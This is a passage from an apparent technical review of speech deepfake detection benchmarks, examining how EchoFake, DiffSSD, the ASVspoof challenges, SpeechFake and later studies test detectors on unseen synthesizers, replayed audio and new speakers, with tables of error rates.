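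Detectors trained on EchoFake may have avoided this problem in a different way. EchoFake's labels count both replay and synthesis as spoofing, so a detector can reject a replayed synthetic clip by detecting only the replay. The wav2vec 2.0 detector rejected 97.13% of these clips, which is useful if replay itself is grounds for suspicion, but is not good evidence that traces of unseen synthesizers remain after a clip is played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

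The version of ReplayFactor trained on EchoFake did poorly on ReplayDF, even though it learns about origin separately. Its F1 score was 38.31% for replayed real speech and 40.32% for replayed synthetic speech. F1 combines the share of a class that a detector finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. The other detectors He and colleagues tried did worse, but guessing at random between the two classes would give about 50%, since ReplayDF contains equal numbers of each.

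### A closed-set test that is not closed for every detector

In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their company's commercial detector, ARCAS, on ten public benchmarks without adjusting it for any of them. On EchoFake, ARCAS had an EER of 10.83% on the closed-set test and 7.74% on the open-set test, whereas the open-set EER is usually higher.

The closed-set test is closed only for detectors trained on EchoFake. ARCAS was not tuned on EchoFake's training set, so for ARCAS this test is just the harder of two collections of clips.

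The replay conditions account for most of the difference. In the closed-set test, the EER on replayed clips alone was 22.82% in the meeting room and 20.88% in the small home room, compared with 14.30% in the office used for the open-set test. Recording equipment also affected the EER, which within the open-set test was 7.03% for clips recorded on the Xiaomi phone and 25.61% for those recorded on wired earbuds.

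Selvarajan and colleagues compare ARCAS's 7.74% error with the 11.86% of Zhang and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 detector and report that ARCAS has the lower error. The two numbers are not comparable, because accepting a replayed real clip is correct in the ARCAS evaluation, where replayed speech keeps its original label, but was the wav2vec 2.0 detector's most common error. The comparison with the 37.81% error of a detector trained on WaveFake has the same flaw.

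ARCAS's results would be very different under EchoFake's labels. At its default threshold in the open-set test, ARCAS accepted 99.67% of replayed real clips, about 40% of replayed synthetic clips and about 0.1% of plain synthetic ones, or about 47% of all clips labeled as spoofs in EchoFake. That figure is the error rate at one threshold, not an EER, and a stricter threshold would reject more of these clips. Still, it shows how much of ARCAS's apparent lead could depend on the labels.

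The detectors trained on EchoFake rejected 65.9–67.6% of replayed real speech, although the ARCAS paper states that they "pass only 65.9–67.6%" of it. The arithmetic confirms this correction for the wav2vec 2.0 detector, because its three open-set acceptance rates (0.34%, 2.87% and 32.36%) average to its EER of 11.86%.

The most useful ARCAS results are those reported separately for plain and replayed speech. Over both tests combined, the EER was 0.15% on plain clips and 16.29% on replayed ones. The first figure shows that plain speech from all eleven synthesizers can be almost perfectly separated from plain real speech, a kind of comparison missing from Zhang and colleagues' results. Whether any of those synthesizers was unseen depends on what Neural Defend used to train ARCAS.

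Replay also revealed differences among synthesizers that did not appear in plain speech. ARCAS detected 99.84% of all plain synthetic clips. With plain and replayed clips pooled, it detected 96.2% of those from SpeechT5 but only 60.7% of those from LLaSA. If it detected nearly all the plain clips from both synthesizers, and half of each synthesizer's clips were replayed, then it detected more than 90% of the replayed SpeechT5 clips but only about a fifth of the replayed LLaSA clips. Both synthesizers are in the closed-set test, so different replay equipment is unlikely to explain the gap.

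### DiffSSD

*DiffSSD* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) has a simpler design with no replay. Its 70,000 synthetic clips come from ten TTS systems, most of them based on diffusion, which produces speech by gradually removing noise from a random signal. Seven systems, including the commercial service ElevenLabs, appear in training, validation and test. The other three, DiffGAN-TTS, UnitSpeech and the commercial service PlayHT, appear only in the test.

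A later paper, *Bridging Attribution and Open-Set Detection using Graph-Augmented Instance Learning in Synthetic Speech* (Akhtar, Girish and colleagues, 2026), gives ElevenLabs as an example of a held-out system, although the original split puts 2,000 ElevenLabs clips in the training set. The paper's task was open-set attribution, so its error rates don't measure how well a system tells real speech from fake.

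Only some of the voices in DiffSSD's test set are new. Bhagtani and colleagues split the real recordings at random, so the same 74 people appear in every part. For systems that can clone voices, they say they used four cloned speakers for training, one for validation and five others for the test. But the test set contains all 5,000 PlayHT clips, and at 500 clips per speaker, these must come from all ten voices, including the four used for training. UnitSpeech has the same problem, with the same number of clips.

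DiffGAN-TTS is a rare case of a new synthesizer with a familiar voice. It speaks in the voice of LJ Speech, a popular collection of recordings by one reader, and so do three of the systems in the training set. A separate EER for DiffGAN-TTS would have been valuable, but Bhagtani and colleagues report EERs only for all ten systems together:

| Detector | Validation (seven seen systems) | Test (the same seven and three new ones) | Change in points |
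|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 1.51% | 3.00% | +1.49 |
| PaSST | 0.08% | 3.53% | +3.45 |
| MFCC-ResNet | 4.37% | 6.69% | +2.32 |
| Spec-ResNet | 1.69% | 11.00% | +9.31 |
| LFCC-GMM | 25.20% | 22.04% | −3.16 |

Four of the five detectors did worse on the test, as one would expect if the new systems were harder to detect. The increases in EER were small compared with the effect of replacing the training data. When Bhagtani and colleagues trained the Wav2Vec2 detector on ASVspoof 2019 instead, its EER on the DiffSSD test was 48.53%.

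The pooled figures probably understate the difficulty of the harder systems. The three new systems supply only 15,000 of the 42,500 synthetic test clips. Bhagtani and colleagues report that PaSST detected most systems perfectly, including systems held out of training, so its errors must be concentrated in the others. An EER of 3.53% means that PaSST accepted about 1,500 synthetic clips as real. A single system with 5,000 test clips could account for all of them if PaSST missed 30% of that system's clips.

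## The ASVspoof challenges: new synthesizers and new speakers together

EchoFake and DiffSSD compare how detectors perform on seen and unseen synthesizers. The ASVspoof challenges, the main public competitions for synthetic speech detectors, included a similar comparison when they began in 2015 but gradually dropped it. In the latest edition, ASVspoof 5, none of the synthesizers or speakers in the official evaluation appear in the official training data.

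### Known and unknown attacks in 2015

Before the first ASVspoof challenge, most researchers tested a detector on the same synthesis method they had trained it on. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) objected in *ASVspoof 2015* that people defending a real system don't know the attack in advance, so such results exaggerate how well detectors work.

The organizers of ASVspoof 2015 divided 106 speakers into separate groups for training (25), development (35) and evaluation (46). They used ten spoofing attacks, labeled S1 to S10. The training and development sets contained only S1 to S5, the "known" attacks. The evaluation set contained all ten, including S6 to S10, the "unknown" attacks.

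All the evaluation speakers were therefore new, but only half the synthesizers were. The 2015 challenge compared every attack with the same 9,404 real clips, so any difference between a detector's EERs on known and unknown attacks comes from the synthetic clips. This makes it a fairly clean test of new synthesizers, though it can't measure the effect of new speakers.

Sixteen teams entered. These five show the range of results, with each EER averaged over five attacks:

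| Team | Known attacks | Unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408% | 2.013% |
| B | 0.008% | 3.922% |
| D | 0.003% | 5.231% |
| I | 0.005% | 7.447% |
| P | 21.206% | 21.831% |

Team A had the lowest error on unknown attacks but ranked tenth on known ones. Team I ranked second on known attacks and ninth on unknown ones. Team P's detector performed about equally poorly on both.

Wu and colleagues point out that the lowest error on unknown attacks (2.013%) is 671 times the lowest on known attacks (0.003%). I don't think that ratio means much, because the two figures come from different teams and 0.003% amounts to only one or two misclassified real clips across all five known attacks. Team A's error rose about fivefold from known to unknown attacks.

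One attack, S10, was much harder than the rest, with error rates approaching 50%. An EER of 50% on one attack adds ten points to the average over the five unknown attacks. Team D's average of 5.231% could come entirely from an EER of about 26% on S10, with no errors on the other four.

S10 also differed most from the training data. S6 to S9 were voice conversion systems that used a vocoder called STRAIGHT, as did S1 to S4. S10 came from MaryTTS, an open-source unit-selection system that joins pieces of recorded speech without a vocoder. A detector that had learned to recognize traces of STRAIGHT could use them to detect S6 to S9 but not S10.

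Wu and colleagues argue that the error rate on the most effective attacks may be more representative than the average, because fraudsters are likely to concentrate on whatever works best.

### The 2019 and 2021 challenges

The 2017 challenge was about replayed recordings. Synthetic speech returned in 2019 in the "logical access" part, which simulates an attacker feeding it into a system such as telephone banking without playing it through a loudspeaker.

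*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) again used different speakers in each part, dividing 107 speakers from the VCTK corpus into 20 for training, 20 for development and 67 for evaluation. The training and development parts share six attacks, A01 to A06. The evaluation part has thirteen, A07 to A19, of which eleven are new.

Of the other two, A16 uses the same algorithm as A04, a unit-selection system based on MaryTTS, and A19 uses the same algorithm as A06, a voice conversion system. The organizers kept both algorithms as known references but built the evaluation versions from different speakers' recordings. A detector's errors on A16 and A19 therefore give some idea of how it handles new speakers when the algorithm is familiar.

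*Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation set as disjoint from the training set, with eleven unseen algorithms. The number eleven is correct, but the other two of the thirteen attacks use algorithms from the training set. If all thirteen contribute equal numbers of clips, those two account for about 15% of the synthetic evaluation clips.

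A04 and A16 also use the same method as S10, the MaryTTS synthesizer that was the hardest unseen attack of 2015. It became a seen attack in 2019 because that year's training data includes MaryTTS speech.

The 2019 challenge attracted 62 teams. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *ASVspoof 2019* that specific attacks again dominated the results. Researchers later found that detectors could also exploit unintended cues in the data, such as the length of the silence around the speech.

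In 2021, the organizers added transmission and compression effects, so detectors had to cope with changes in the audio channel as well as new attacks. They also added a separate deepfake task, which used about 100 VCTK speakers and another 26 from two voice conversion competitions.

### The design of ASVspoof 5

All these editions relied mainly on about 100 people recorded in a studio. For ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, the organizers switched to audiobooks that volunteers had recorded at home for LibriVox, a free public collection. This gave them almost 2,000 speakers with many different microphones and rooms:

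| | Training | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 400 | 785 | 737 |
| Attacks | 8 (all TTS) | 8 (5 TTS, 3 VC) | 16 (6 TTS, 3 VC, 7 adversarial) |
| Real clips | 18,797 | 31,334 | 138,688 |
| Synthetic clips | 163,560 | 109,616 | 542,086 |
| Compression | None | None | 11 conditions, plus uncompressed clips |
| Processing to remove unintended cues | No | Yes | Yes |

An adversarial attack here is a synthesizer's output passed through a filter tuned to fool either a detector or a speaker verification system.

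The three parts share no speakers or complete attacks, but several evaluation attacks are variants of earlier ones. A20 and A23, for example, are filtered versions of A12 and A09 from the development part.

The design suits comparisons between detectors because every team faces the same unfamiliar material. In the closed condition, where entrants could train only on the official training data, the best entry had an EER of 8.61%, compared with 29.12% for AASIST, the better of the organizers' two baseline detectors. In the open condition, which also allowed outside data and pretrained models, the best EER was 2.59%.

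Team T47 had an EER of 9.18% in both conditions without using a pretrained model. According to the challenge summary by Wang and colleagues, the team ranked second in the closed condition but 26th in the open one.

The evaluation has no seen synthesizers or speakers for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of new synthesizers from the effect of new speakers. The development part has the same limitation. AASIST's EER was 17.83% on the development part and 25.28% on the uncompressed evaluation clips, but both the speakers and the attacks changed between these sets.

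The effect of compression is easier to isolate because the evaluation has compressed and uncompressed clips from the same attacks. AASIST's EER was 30.61% on the compressed clips, about five percentage points higher than on the uncompressed ones.

The organizers produced material that could fill part of the gap. Wang and colleagues report in the database paper that they used the eight training synthesizers to make 226,000 clips in the voices of another group of speakers. These clips helped them develop "surrogate" detectors, on which attack contributors could test their systems. A detector's EER on this set would show how well it handles new speakers with familiar synthesizers.

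Contributors could adjust their attacks using feedback from surrogate detectors, which were trained on the official training data and included versions of both baselines. The evaluation attacks are therefore not a random sample of new synthesizers. Wang and colleagues describe the use of this feedback as modest, but the filters in A18, A20 and A23 were tuned against AASIST, so AASIST's overall error rate partly measures its resistance to deliberate attack.

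### Which attacks were hard

The main measure in ASVspoof 5 was the minimum detection cost, or minDCF, which gives different weights to the two kinds of error:

cost = 1.90 × (share of real clips rejected) + (share of synthetic clips accepted)

The minDCF is the lowest cost across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that accepts every clip scores 1. The weight of 1.90 comes from assuming that 5% of clips are synthetic and that accepting a synthetic clip is ten times as costly as rejecting a real one.

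The results paper by Wang and colleagues compares eight of the attacks, using the better half of the entries. In the closed condition, the hardest of the eight was A19, which is MaryTTS again. (ASVspoof 5 uses new attack numbers, so this is not the A19 of 2019.) The easiest were A21 and A29, both modern zero-shot TTS systems.

The baseline results cover every attack. These are AASIST's EERs for the nine evaluation attacks without adversarial filters, along with the related systems that the database paper identifies:

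| Attack | Related earlier system | EER, uncompressed | EER, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17, ZMM-TTS | None named | 8.30% | 19.18% |
| A19, MaryTTS | A12 (development) | 62.60% | 59.32% |
| A21, ToucanTTS | A09 (development) | 6.63% | 20.46% |
| A22, ToucanTTS | A10 (development) | 8.05% | 20.81% |
| A24, voice conversion | A16 (development), in part | 3.63% | 16.41% |
| A25, DiffVC | None named | 9.76% | 24.77% |
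| A26, voice conversion | A16 (development) | 20.03% | 35.17% |
| A28, YourTTS | A14 (development), A08 (training) | 23.17% | 35.05% |
| A29, XTTS | None named | 1.19% | 11.20% |

All nine attacks were unseen, but their EERs on uncompressed audio ranged from 1.19% to 62.60%. The oldest kind of system was the hardest to detect, and XTTS, one of the more recent, was the easiest. An unseen synthesizer does not necessarily use new technology, and neither property is enough to make it hard to detect.

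A19 may have been hard for the same reason as S10 in 2015. All eight training attacks use HiFi-GAN, a neural vocoder, whereas MaryTTS uses none. AASIST's EER was also above 50%, at 78.90%, on A12, the simpler unit-selection system in the development part.

The vocoder alone can't explain why some synthesizers are harder to detect, because XTTS and YourTTS both use HiFi-GAN and AASIST was much worse at detecting YourTTS. This was so even though the training data includes a system related to YourTTS, A08, while the database paper names no such system for XTTS.

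A synthesizer's architecture is not enough to predict how hard it will be to detect. AASIST had an EER of 1.18% on A14, a version of YourTTS that a contributor trained on the challenge's own data, and 23.17% on uncompressed clips from A28, a publicly released version trained on outside data. The speakers also differed, so the comparison isn't perfect. But an automatic estimate of sound quality separated A14 from real speech almost perfectly and did much worse on A28, which suggests that A28 sounded far more natural.

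An attack can also become harder to detect without a new synthesizer. A18 is A17 with an adversarial filter added. On uncompressed clips, the filter raised AASIST's EER from 8.30% to 52.24%. It was tuned against AASIST, but it also raised RawNet2's EER from 14.48% to 53.24%.

In the open condition, A19 went from the hardest attack to one of the easiest. The hardest was now A28, with a minDCF of 0.33. At the threshold where both error rates equal the EER, the cost is 2.90 times the EER. The minDCF can't be higher than this cost, so the EER for A28 was at least 11%.

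Most of the leading open entries used pretrained speech models, which probably explains much of the improvement on A19. But the ban on overlap did not cover synthesizers, so a team could have added the ASVspoof 2019 training set, which includes MaryTTS, to its training data, and A19 would then have been a seen synthesizer.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the attack. The top three closed entries ranked differently on A18 than on A21, so the overall ranking reflects this particular mix of attacks. Four of the five best open entries had EERs mostly above 10% on other datasets.

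### Compression that resembles synthesis

The evaluation clips went through ordinary compression formats such as MP3, simulated phone calls, and Encodec, which uses a neural network to compress and rebuild sound. Detection was hardest with Encodec, alone or after MP3, followed by the formats with narrow telephone bandwidth.

In the closed condition, the best entry had a minDCF of 0.35 on Encodec clips, and the second-best had 0.55. In the open condition, the median for the better half of the entries was 0.26 on Encodec clips and less than 0.2 on clips compressed without Encodec.

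Encodec can leave traces in real speech that resemble those of a vocoder. A detector that looks for signs of a neural network will tend to reject such a clip, but ASVspoof 5 labels it as real because no TTS or voice conversion system produced it. Some participants asked whether the definition of spoofed speech needed rethinking, and Wang and colleagues agree that it should evolve.

### How pretraining can undo a holdout

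ASVspoof 5 was especially likely to share speakers with the data used to pretrain speech models, because its audiobooks came from LibriVox, which also supplied LibriSpeech and LibriLight, two collections that developers often use for pretraining.

Many popular models were trained on LibriSpeech, so the organizers removed all of its speakers from the evaluation set. Entrants could then use those models without breaking the rule against shared speakers. The organizers did not remove LibriLight's speakers, so models pretrained on LibriLight were barred.

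Models pretrained on VCTK were also acceptable, since VCTK is a separate set of studio recordings. But the same models would break this rule on ASVspoof 2019, where all the speakers come from VCTK.

This kind of overlap mainly affects the speaker holdout, because pretraining uses mostly real speech. The synthesizers can remain unseen unless the model was further trained on synthetic speech, as the encoder in ReplayFactor was.

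Wang and colleagues expect overlap to become harder to avoid, as the builders of detectors and synthesizers increasingly draw on the same huge public collections. It had already happened with one of their own attacks, A17, whose training data included about 2,400 clips from 12 people in the evaluation set, though not the clips used in the test.

A17 was no more convincing when it imitated the 12 speakers it had trained on than when it imitated the others. A speaker verification system had an EER of 42.51% on those 12 speakers and 44.65% on the rest.

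That result concerns the synthesizer, and a detector might still perform better on speakers in its training data. One could test this by comparing how often a detector pretrained on LibriLight wrongly rejects genuine speech from evaluation speakers who are in LibriLight and from those who are not.

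## How much an unseen synthesizer differs from the seen ones

An unseen synthesizer may be a small update of one in the training data, or it may use a method that the training data doesn't cover. Testing on either counts as open-set, but error rates tend to rise as the test synthesizers become less like those in training. In one exception, from ASVspoof 5, AASIST performed far worse on YourTTS (A28), which has a relative in the training data, than on XTTS (A29), which has no named relative there.

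### Text-to-speech, cloning and vocoder-only speech

Huang and colleagues sorted the 30 open-source tools in SpeechFake into three groups. The TTS tools read text aloud in one of their own voices. The VC tools copy a voice from a reference recording. The words can come from text or another recording, so this group includes zero-shot cloning as well as ordinary voice conversion.

The third group is neural vocoders used on their own. In a complete synthesizer, the vocoder turns an acoustic description of the speech, such as a spectrogram, into a waveform. Huang and colleagues instead computed that description from a real recording and had the vocoder rebuild the sound. The words, timing and voice remain those of the real speaker, and only the waveform is artificial.

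They trained AASIST, and a version of it that uses wav2vec 2.0, on one group at a time. They then tested each detector on all three groups and on ten commercial TTS services that appear in none of the training sets. The EERs were:

| Detector and training group | TTS | VC | Vocoder-only | Commercial TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, TTS | 0.44% | 16.85% | 25.66% | 0.53% |
| AASIST, VC | 18.71% | 2.18% | 35.31% | 14.34% |
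| AASIST, vocoder-only | 23.44% | 41.63% | 9.53% | 26.87% |
| wav2vec 2.0, TTS | 1.01% | 9.78% | 14.34% | 0.20% |
| wav2vec 2.0, VC | 5.81% | 3.82% | 18.26% | 9.35% |
| wav2vec 2.0, vocoder-only | 9.34% | 17.38% | 7.77% | 23.79% |

AASIST trained on TTS tools was almost as accurate on the commercial services as on those tools, and the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 version was more accurate on the commercial services. Both did far worse on the VC group and worse again on vocoder-only speech, though the wav2vec 2.0 version's error rates on these two groups were more than 40% lower than AASIST's. Every test has 37,854 real clips, apparently the same ones, so the differences within a row come from the synthetic clips.

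The commercial services may be less new to the detectors than they seem, because one of the ten is Microsoft's and the training tools include EdgeTTS, which gets its speech from a Microsoft online service. Fish Speech and CosyVoice belong to both the TTS and VC groups, so when detectors trained on TTS are tested on VC, some of the clips come from tools that also produced the detectors' training speech.

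The variety of the TTS group, which has 18 tools, probably helped too. When Huang and colleagues trained each detector on a single recent generator, errors were low on that generator and much higher on others. A few detectors were exceptions, such as one trained on FireRedTTS that did well on ChatTTS.

The largest current change in how synthesizers work is the move from vocoders to neural codecs such as Encodec. King reports that codecs dominate in the latest models. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), TTS systems that use codecs were the hardest for existing detectors to catch. The change can also affect which detector performs best. Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, compared 12 ways of representing sound, using the same simple classifier for each. The pretrained model XLS-R did best on the whole test set, but another representation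 did best on speech from an unseen codec.

### Whether new fakes are harder or just different

A detector may fail on a new synthesizer because the speech contains less evidence of synthesis, or because the evidence is unlike anything in its training data. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. Let E(A→B) be the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. If D is the original collection and D′ the new one, then:

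E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

The left side is the total rise in error. The first bracket is the "hardness gap", which shows how much worse a detector of the same design does on the new collection even after training on it. The second is the "difference gap", the part of the error that disappears when the detector trains on the new collection instead of the old one. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, but its tables count a rise in error as positive, as here.)

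In the SpeechFake results, the error of AASIST trained on TTS rises by 25.22 points from familiar TTS to vocoder-only speech. Training on vocoder-only speech still leaves an error of 9.53% on that speech, so 9.09 points of the rise count as hardness and the other 16.13 as difference. For the VC group, the split is 1.74 points of hardness and 14.67 of difference. Vocoder-only speech therefore seems to be both harder and different, but some of the hardness may come from its smaller training set, which had about 161,000 synthetic clips compared with 281,000 for TTS.

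Müller and colleagues applied the method to four detectors, two of which used pretrained models. They used ASVspoof 2019 as the original collection, ignored its official partitions, and randomly split every collection into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trimmed the silence from the ends of the clips to remove a known unintended cue.

As a check, they cut the clips from eight seconds to a quarter of a second, which should make detection harder for any detector. RawNet2's error rose by 33.4 points, and the hardness gap accounted for 30.4 of them. On the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data, which adds synthesizers from voice conversion competitions, errors rose by 14.2 to 26.6 points, depending on the detector, but the hardness gap was at most 1.7 points. The researchers got a similar result with clips of public figures from the internet. They concluded that new fakes were mostly different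 rather than harder, and that larger models alone might not solve the problem.

The difference gap can include much more than differences between synthesizers. The ASVspoof 2021 logical access data contains the same attacks as the 2019 data, sent through telephone systems, yet it produced difference gaps of 9.9 to 15.9 points. A small hardness gap doesn't prove that the synthetic speech is easy to detect, because a detector trained on 80% of a collection can use any quirk that separates that collection's real and synthetic clips.

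The paper also argues that a large difference gap implies a small hardness gap, but the equation allows both to be large. In the test with shortened clips, the wav2vec 2.0 detector had a hardness gap of 11.8 points and a difference gap of 11.2.

### What later studies add

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, regrouped Kwok and colleagues' cross-testing results by the year each synthesizer came out. Errors were fairly low for systems from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. In *AUDETER*, Wang and colleagues also found that detectors were less accurate on newer TTS systems.

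Berisha and colleagues think both explanations apply: new systems fall outside the training data, and synthetic speech increasingly overlaps with real speech, which makes some errors unavoidable. They didn't retrain the detector on the 2024 systems, so their results can't show how much each contributes.

How convincing speech sounds to people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a detector to catch. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged speech from 138 systems. The share of fakes they recognized was lowest, at 61.3–65.9%, for commercial systems and systems built on language models. It was 75.4–76.8% for older designs and flow-matching systems, which gradually transform random noise into speech. Yet Huang and colleagues' TTS-trained detectors caught commercial speech easily, while *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* found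 that Matcha-TTS, a flow-matching system, evaded most detectors.

Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) included the retraining step in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*. They fine-tuned the acoustic model of F5-TTS, which produces the spectrogram, to make its output more like real speech. They kept the vocoder unchanged and didn't use any of the detectors in the tuning.

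The update raised the error rates of three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. On voices from LibriSpeech, the EER of a detector based on XLS-R rose from 15.46% to 19.42%, and that of a small version of AASIST rose from 28.75% to 47.67%. Changes in loudness explained about half of the first increase and nearly two thirds of the second.

Shin and colleagues then retrained the XLS-R detector on clips from the updated synthesizer. Its error on the updated speech fell to 1.71% when the retraining clips used other LibriSpeech speakers, and to 7.46% when they used VCTK speakers. The update had therefore changed the speech but left evidence of synthesis in it. Retraining also lowered the error on the original F5-TTS, to 1.42% and 5.92% respectively, though the retraining data included none of its clips.

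The improvement didn't extend to real LibriSpeech recordings rebuilt with the same vocoder. The detector's error on these was 38.00% before retraining and 40.79% or 35.46% afterwards. Sharing a vocoder was evidently not enough for the improvement to carry over, because most of the evidence in the F5-TTS clips came from the stage before the vocoder. This is consistent with SpeechFake, where detectors trained on TTS did poorly on vocoder-only speech.

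### Leaving out one generator at a time

A result on one unseen synthesizer may depend heavily on which one the researchers happened to hold out. Leave-one-generator-out testing reduces this problem by giving every generator a turn. Liu and Liu used it in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) with seven generators from SpeechFake:

1. Remove all of one generator's clips from the training data.
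2. Train a new detector on the other six generators, with the same real speech and settings each time.
3. Calculate the EER on the held-out generator's clips and a fixed set of 43,117 real clips.
4. Return that generator to the training data and repeat with the next one.

Their detector is a small decision-tree model that takes up about 151 kilobytes. Some of its measurements look for traces of the decoder, the part of a synthesizer that builds the waveform. Different synthesizers often use similar operations there, so a trace learned from one may help with another. With all seven generators in training, the EER was 0.021%. Holding them out one at a time gave:

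| Held-out generator | Synthetic test clips | EER |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 8,309 | 0.014% |
| TorToiSe | 10,388 | 0.288% |
| Fish Speech | 2,853 | 1.046% |
| Parler-TTS | 1,944 | 3.245% |
| StyleTTS2 | 2,024 | 3.845% |
| OpenVoice | 7,211 | 5.065% |
| MeloTTS | 10,388 | 6.747% |

The average error is 2.893%, but it varies by synthesizer. For CosyVoice, the detector misclassified about one synthetic clip and six real ones. MeloTTS and OpenVoice had the highest errors, even though both come from the same developer, MyShell, and each was in the training data when the other was held out. A shared developer is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on one synthesizer will work on another.

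All the real speech in this experiment came from ASVspoof 5 and LibriSeVoc, while all the synthetic speech came from SpeechFake. Any other differences between these collections remain when one generator is held out of training, and they could make its clips easier to detect than clips from a new source.

Each EER also uses a threshold chosen with the held-out generator's labels. In a separate test, Liu and Liu froze the thresholds before trying new sources. They used 1,000 real LibriSpeech recordings and 200 clips from each of four new TTS systems, and compared their detector with four neural networks, including AASIST:

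| Share classified correctly | Liu and Liu's detector | AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Real LibriSpeech | 98.4% | 90.7% |
| CosyVoice2 | 99.5% | 100% |
| VibeVoice | 90.0% | 100% |
| Chatterbox | 89.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 82.5% | 100% |

Fixed thresholds show the two kinds of error separately. AASIST caught every synthetic clip but rejected 9.3% of the real ones, so it may have been treating unfamiliar recordings in general as synthetic. Liu and Liu's detector rejected fewer real clips but missed more than a sixth of the Qwen3-TTS clips.

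Liu and Liu's detector did best on CosyVoice2, the only one of the four generators with an earlier version in the training data. Training on that earlier version may have helped, but the detector may also just find the CosyVoice family easy, since CosyVoice was the easiest generator to detect when they held it out of training. They could test this by removing CosyVoice from the training data and testing on CosyVoice2 again.

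### A much larger gap

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, report a far greater increase in error on unseen systems. They trained a detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST on real Mandarin speech and on clones from three tools, GPT-SoVITS, Bert-VITS2 and RVC. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers with the same tools and 24.84%, about 30 times as high, on eight other systems.

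The paper calls the eight systems cutting-edge, but their publications date from 2022 to 2024, so novelty is not an obvious explanation. The eight are not independent examples, since three are versions of NaturalSpeech and two are versions of PromptTTS. The detector learned from only three tools, compared with six in each of Liu and Liu's trials, and all three are based on the same TTS model, VITS.

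The test used only 157 real clips and 169 synthetic ones, about 21 per system, so chance alone could move the result by several points. Most of the synthetic clips came from closed or demonstration-only systems, and developers tend to publish their best samples. Unfamiliar recording conditions may have added to the errors.

The same detector had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on the two ASVspoof 2021 collections. Hong, Jiang and colleagues present these as tests of a new language, English, but the synthesizers were also absent from the training data. Its open-set error rates were thus about 4% and 25%, and the lower rate came from the tests that also changed the language.

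### Family likeness

*Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026), a study of Indian languages, measured the distance between synthesizers by passing clips through a pretrained speech model, averaging the resulting numbers for each synthesizer, and comparing the averages. The detector caught 7% of the speech from unseen synthesizers when trained on one synthesizer and 51% when trained on four. The largest gains came from adding a synthesizer whose average was close to those of the unseen ones. The added synthesizer's distance from natural speech mattered less.

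Attribution errors can also help identify related synthesizers. In *HISPASpoof*, clips from unseen synthesizers were often mistaken for XTTS-v2, which Risques and colleagues explain by its similarity to XTTS-v1, one of the two unseen systems. But their results combine XTTS-v1 with the other unseen system, Fish Speech, so some of the clips labeled XTTS-v2 may have come from Fish Speech.

On new speakers and the two held-out systems, detectors trained on *HISPASpoof* had EERs between 0.72% and 10.27%, while the same designs trained on ASVspoof 2019 had EERs between 19.92% and 43.23%. Risques and colleagues emphasize the value of training on Spanish, but the Spanish training data also contained XTTS-v2, which is closely related to one of the test systems and may also have helped detection. *DeepFense* (2026), which compares detectors across many collections, traced one case of poor transfer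 to a mismatch in synthesis methods rather than in language.

*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) gives results for each unseen system. Its network compares parts of a clip's spectrogram with stored examples from known synthesizers. The network identified the exact model with 88.06% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.65% when the researchers grouped models that differed only in size or training data, so most of the errors were between models in the same group.

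They then tested it on 11 new families. The network could answer "unknown" if the two best matches were too close, but the table also shows which known system each clip resembled most:

| Unseen system | Most common match | Share of clips with that match | Share labeled "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veena | Orpheus | 99.70% | 2.40% |
| Voxtream | Sesame CSM | 76.80% | 59.20% |
| Higgs Audio V2 | Llasa | 53.00% | 76.50% |
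| OuteTTS | Llasa | 50.60% | 73.70% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | FireRedTTS | 13.10% | 94.20% |

The network almost never recognized Veena as new, probably because Veena and Orpheus both use a Llama language model with about three billion parameters. Llasa, Spark-TTS and Sesame CSM were the most common matches for eight of the 11 families. MiniCPM-o was not clearly related to any known system, and the network usually labeled it "unknown".

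Some of the resemblance in this test may come from the voices rather than the synthesis. Negroni and colleagues found that the network was less accurate in other languages because of four known families whose training clips all used a single reader's voice. An attribution network also learns what distinguishes synthesizers from one another, which may not be what distinguishes them from real speech. The test therefore doesn't show whether a detector trained on Orpheus would catch Veena, though that would be easy to test directly.

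An open-set result should therefore name the held-out synthesizers, give a separate error rate for each, and say which earlier versions or systems of similar design were in the training data. Without those details, one could accurately report an error rate of either 0.53% or 25.66% on unseen synthesizers for the AASIST detector that Huang and colleagues trained on TTS.

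## Tests on other datasets and on recordings found in circulation

When Liu and Liu held out one synthesizer at a time, they kept the real speech the same. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one collection and test it on another, so the kind of real speech nearly always changes. The synthesizers, speakers, microphones, rooms and codecs usually change too, and sometimes the language does. A high error rate then shows that the detector transfers badly, but not which change caused the errors.

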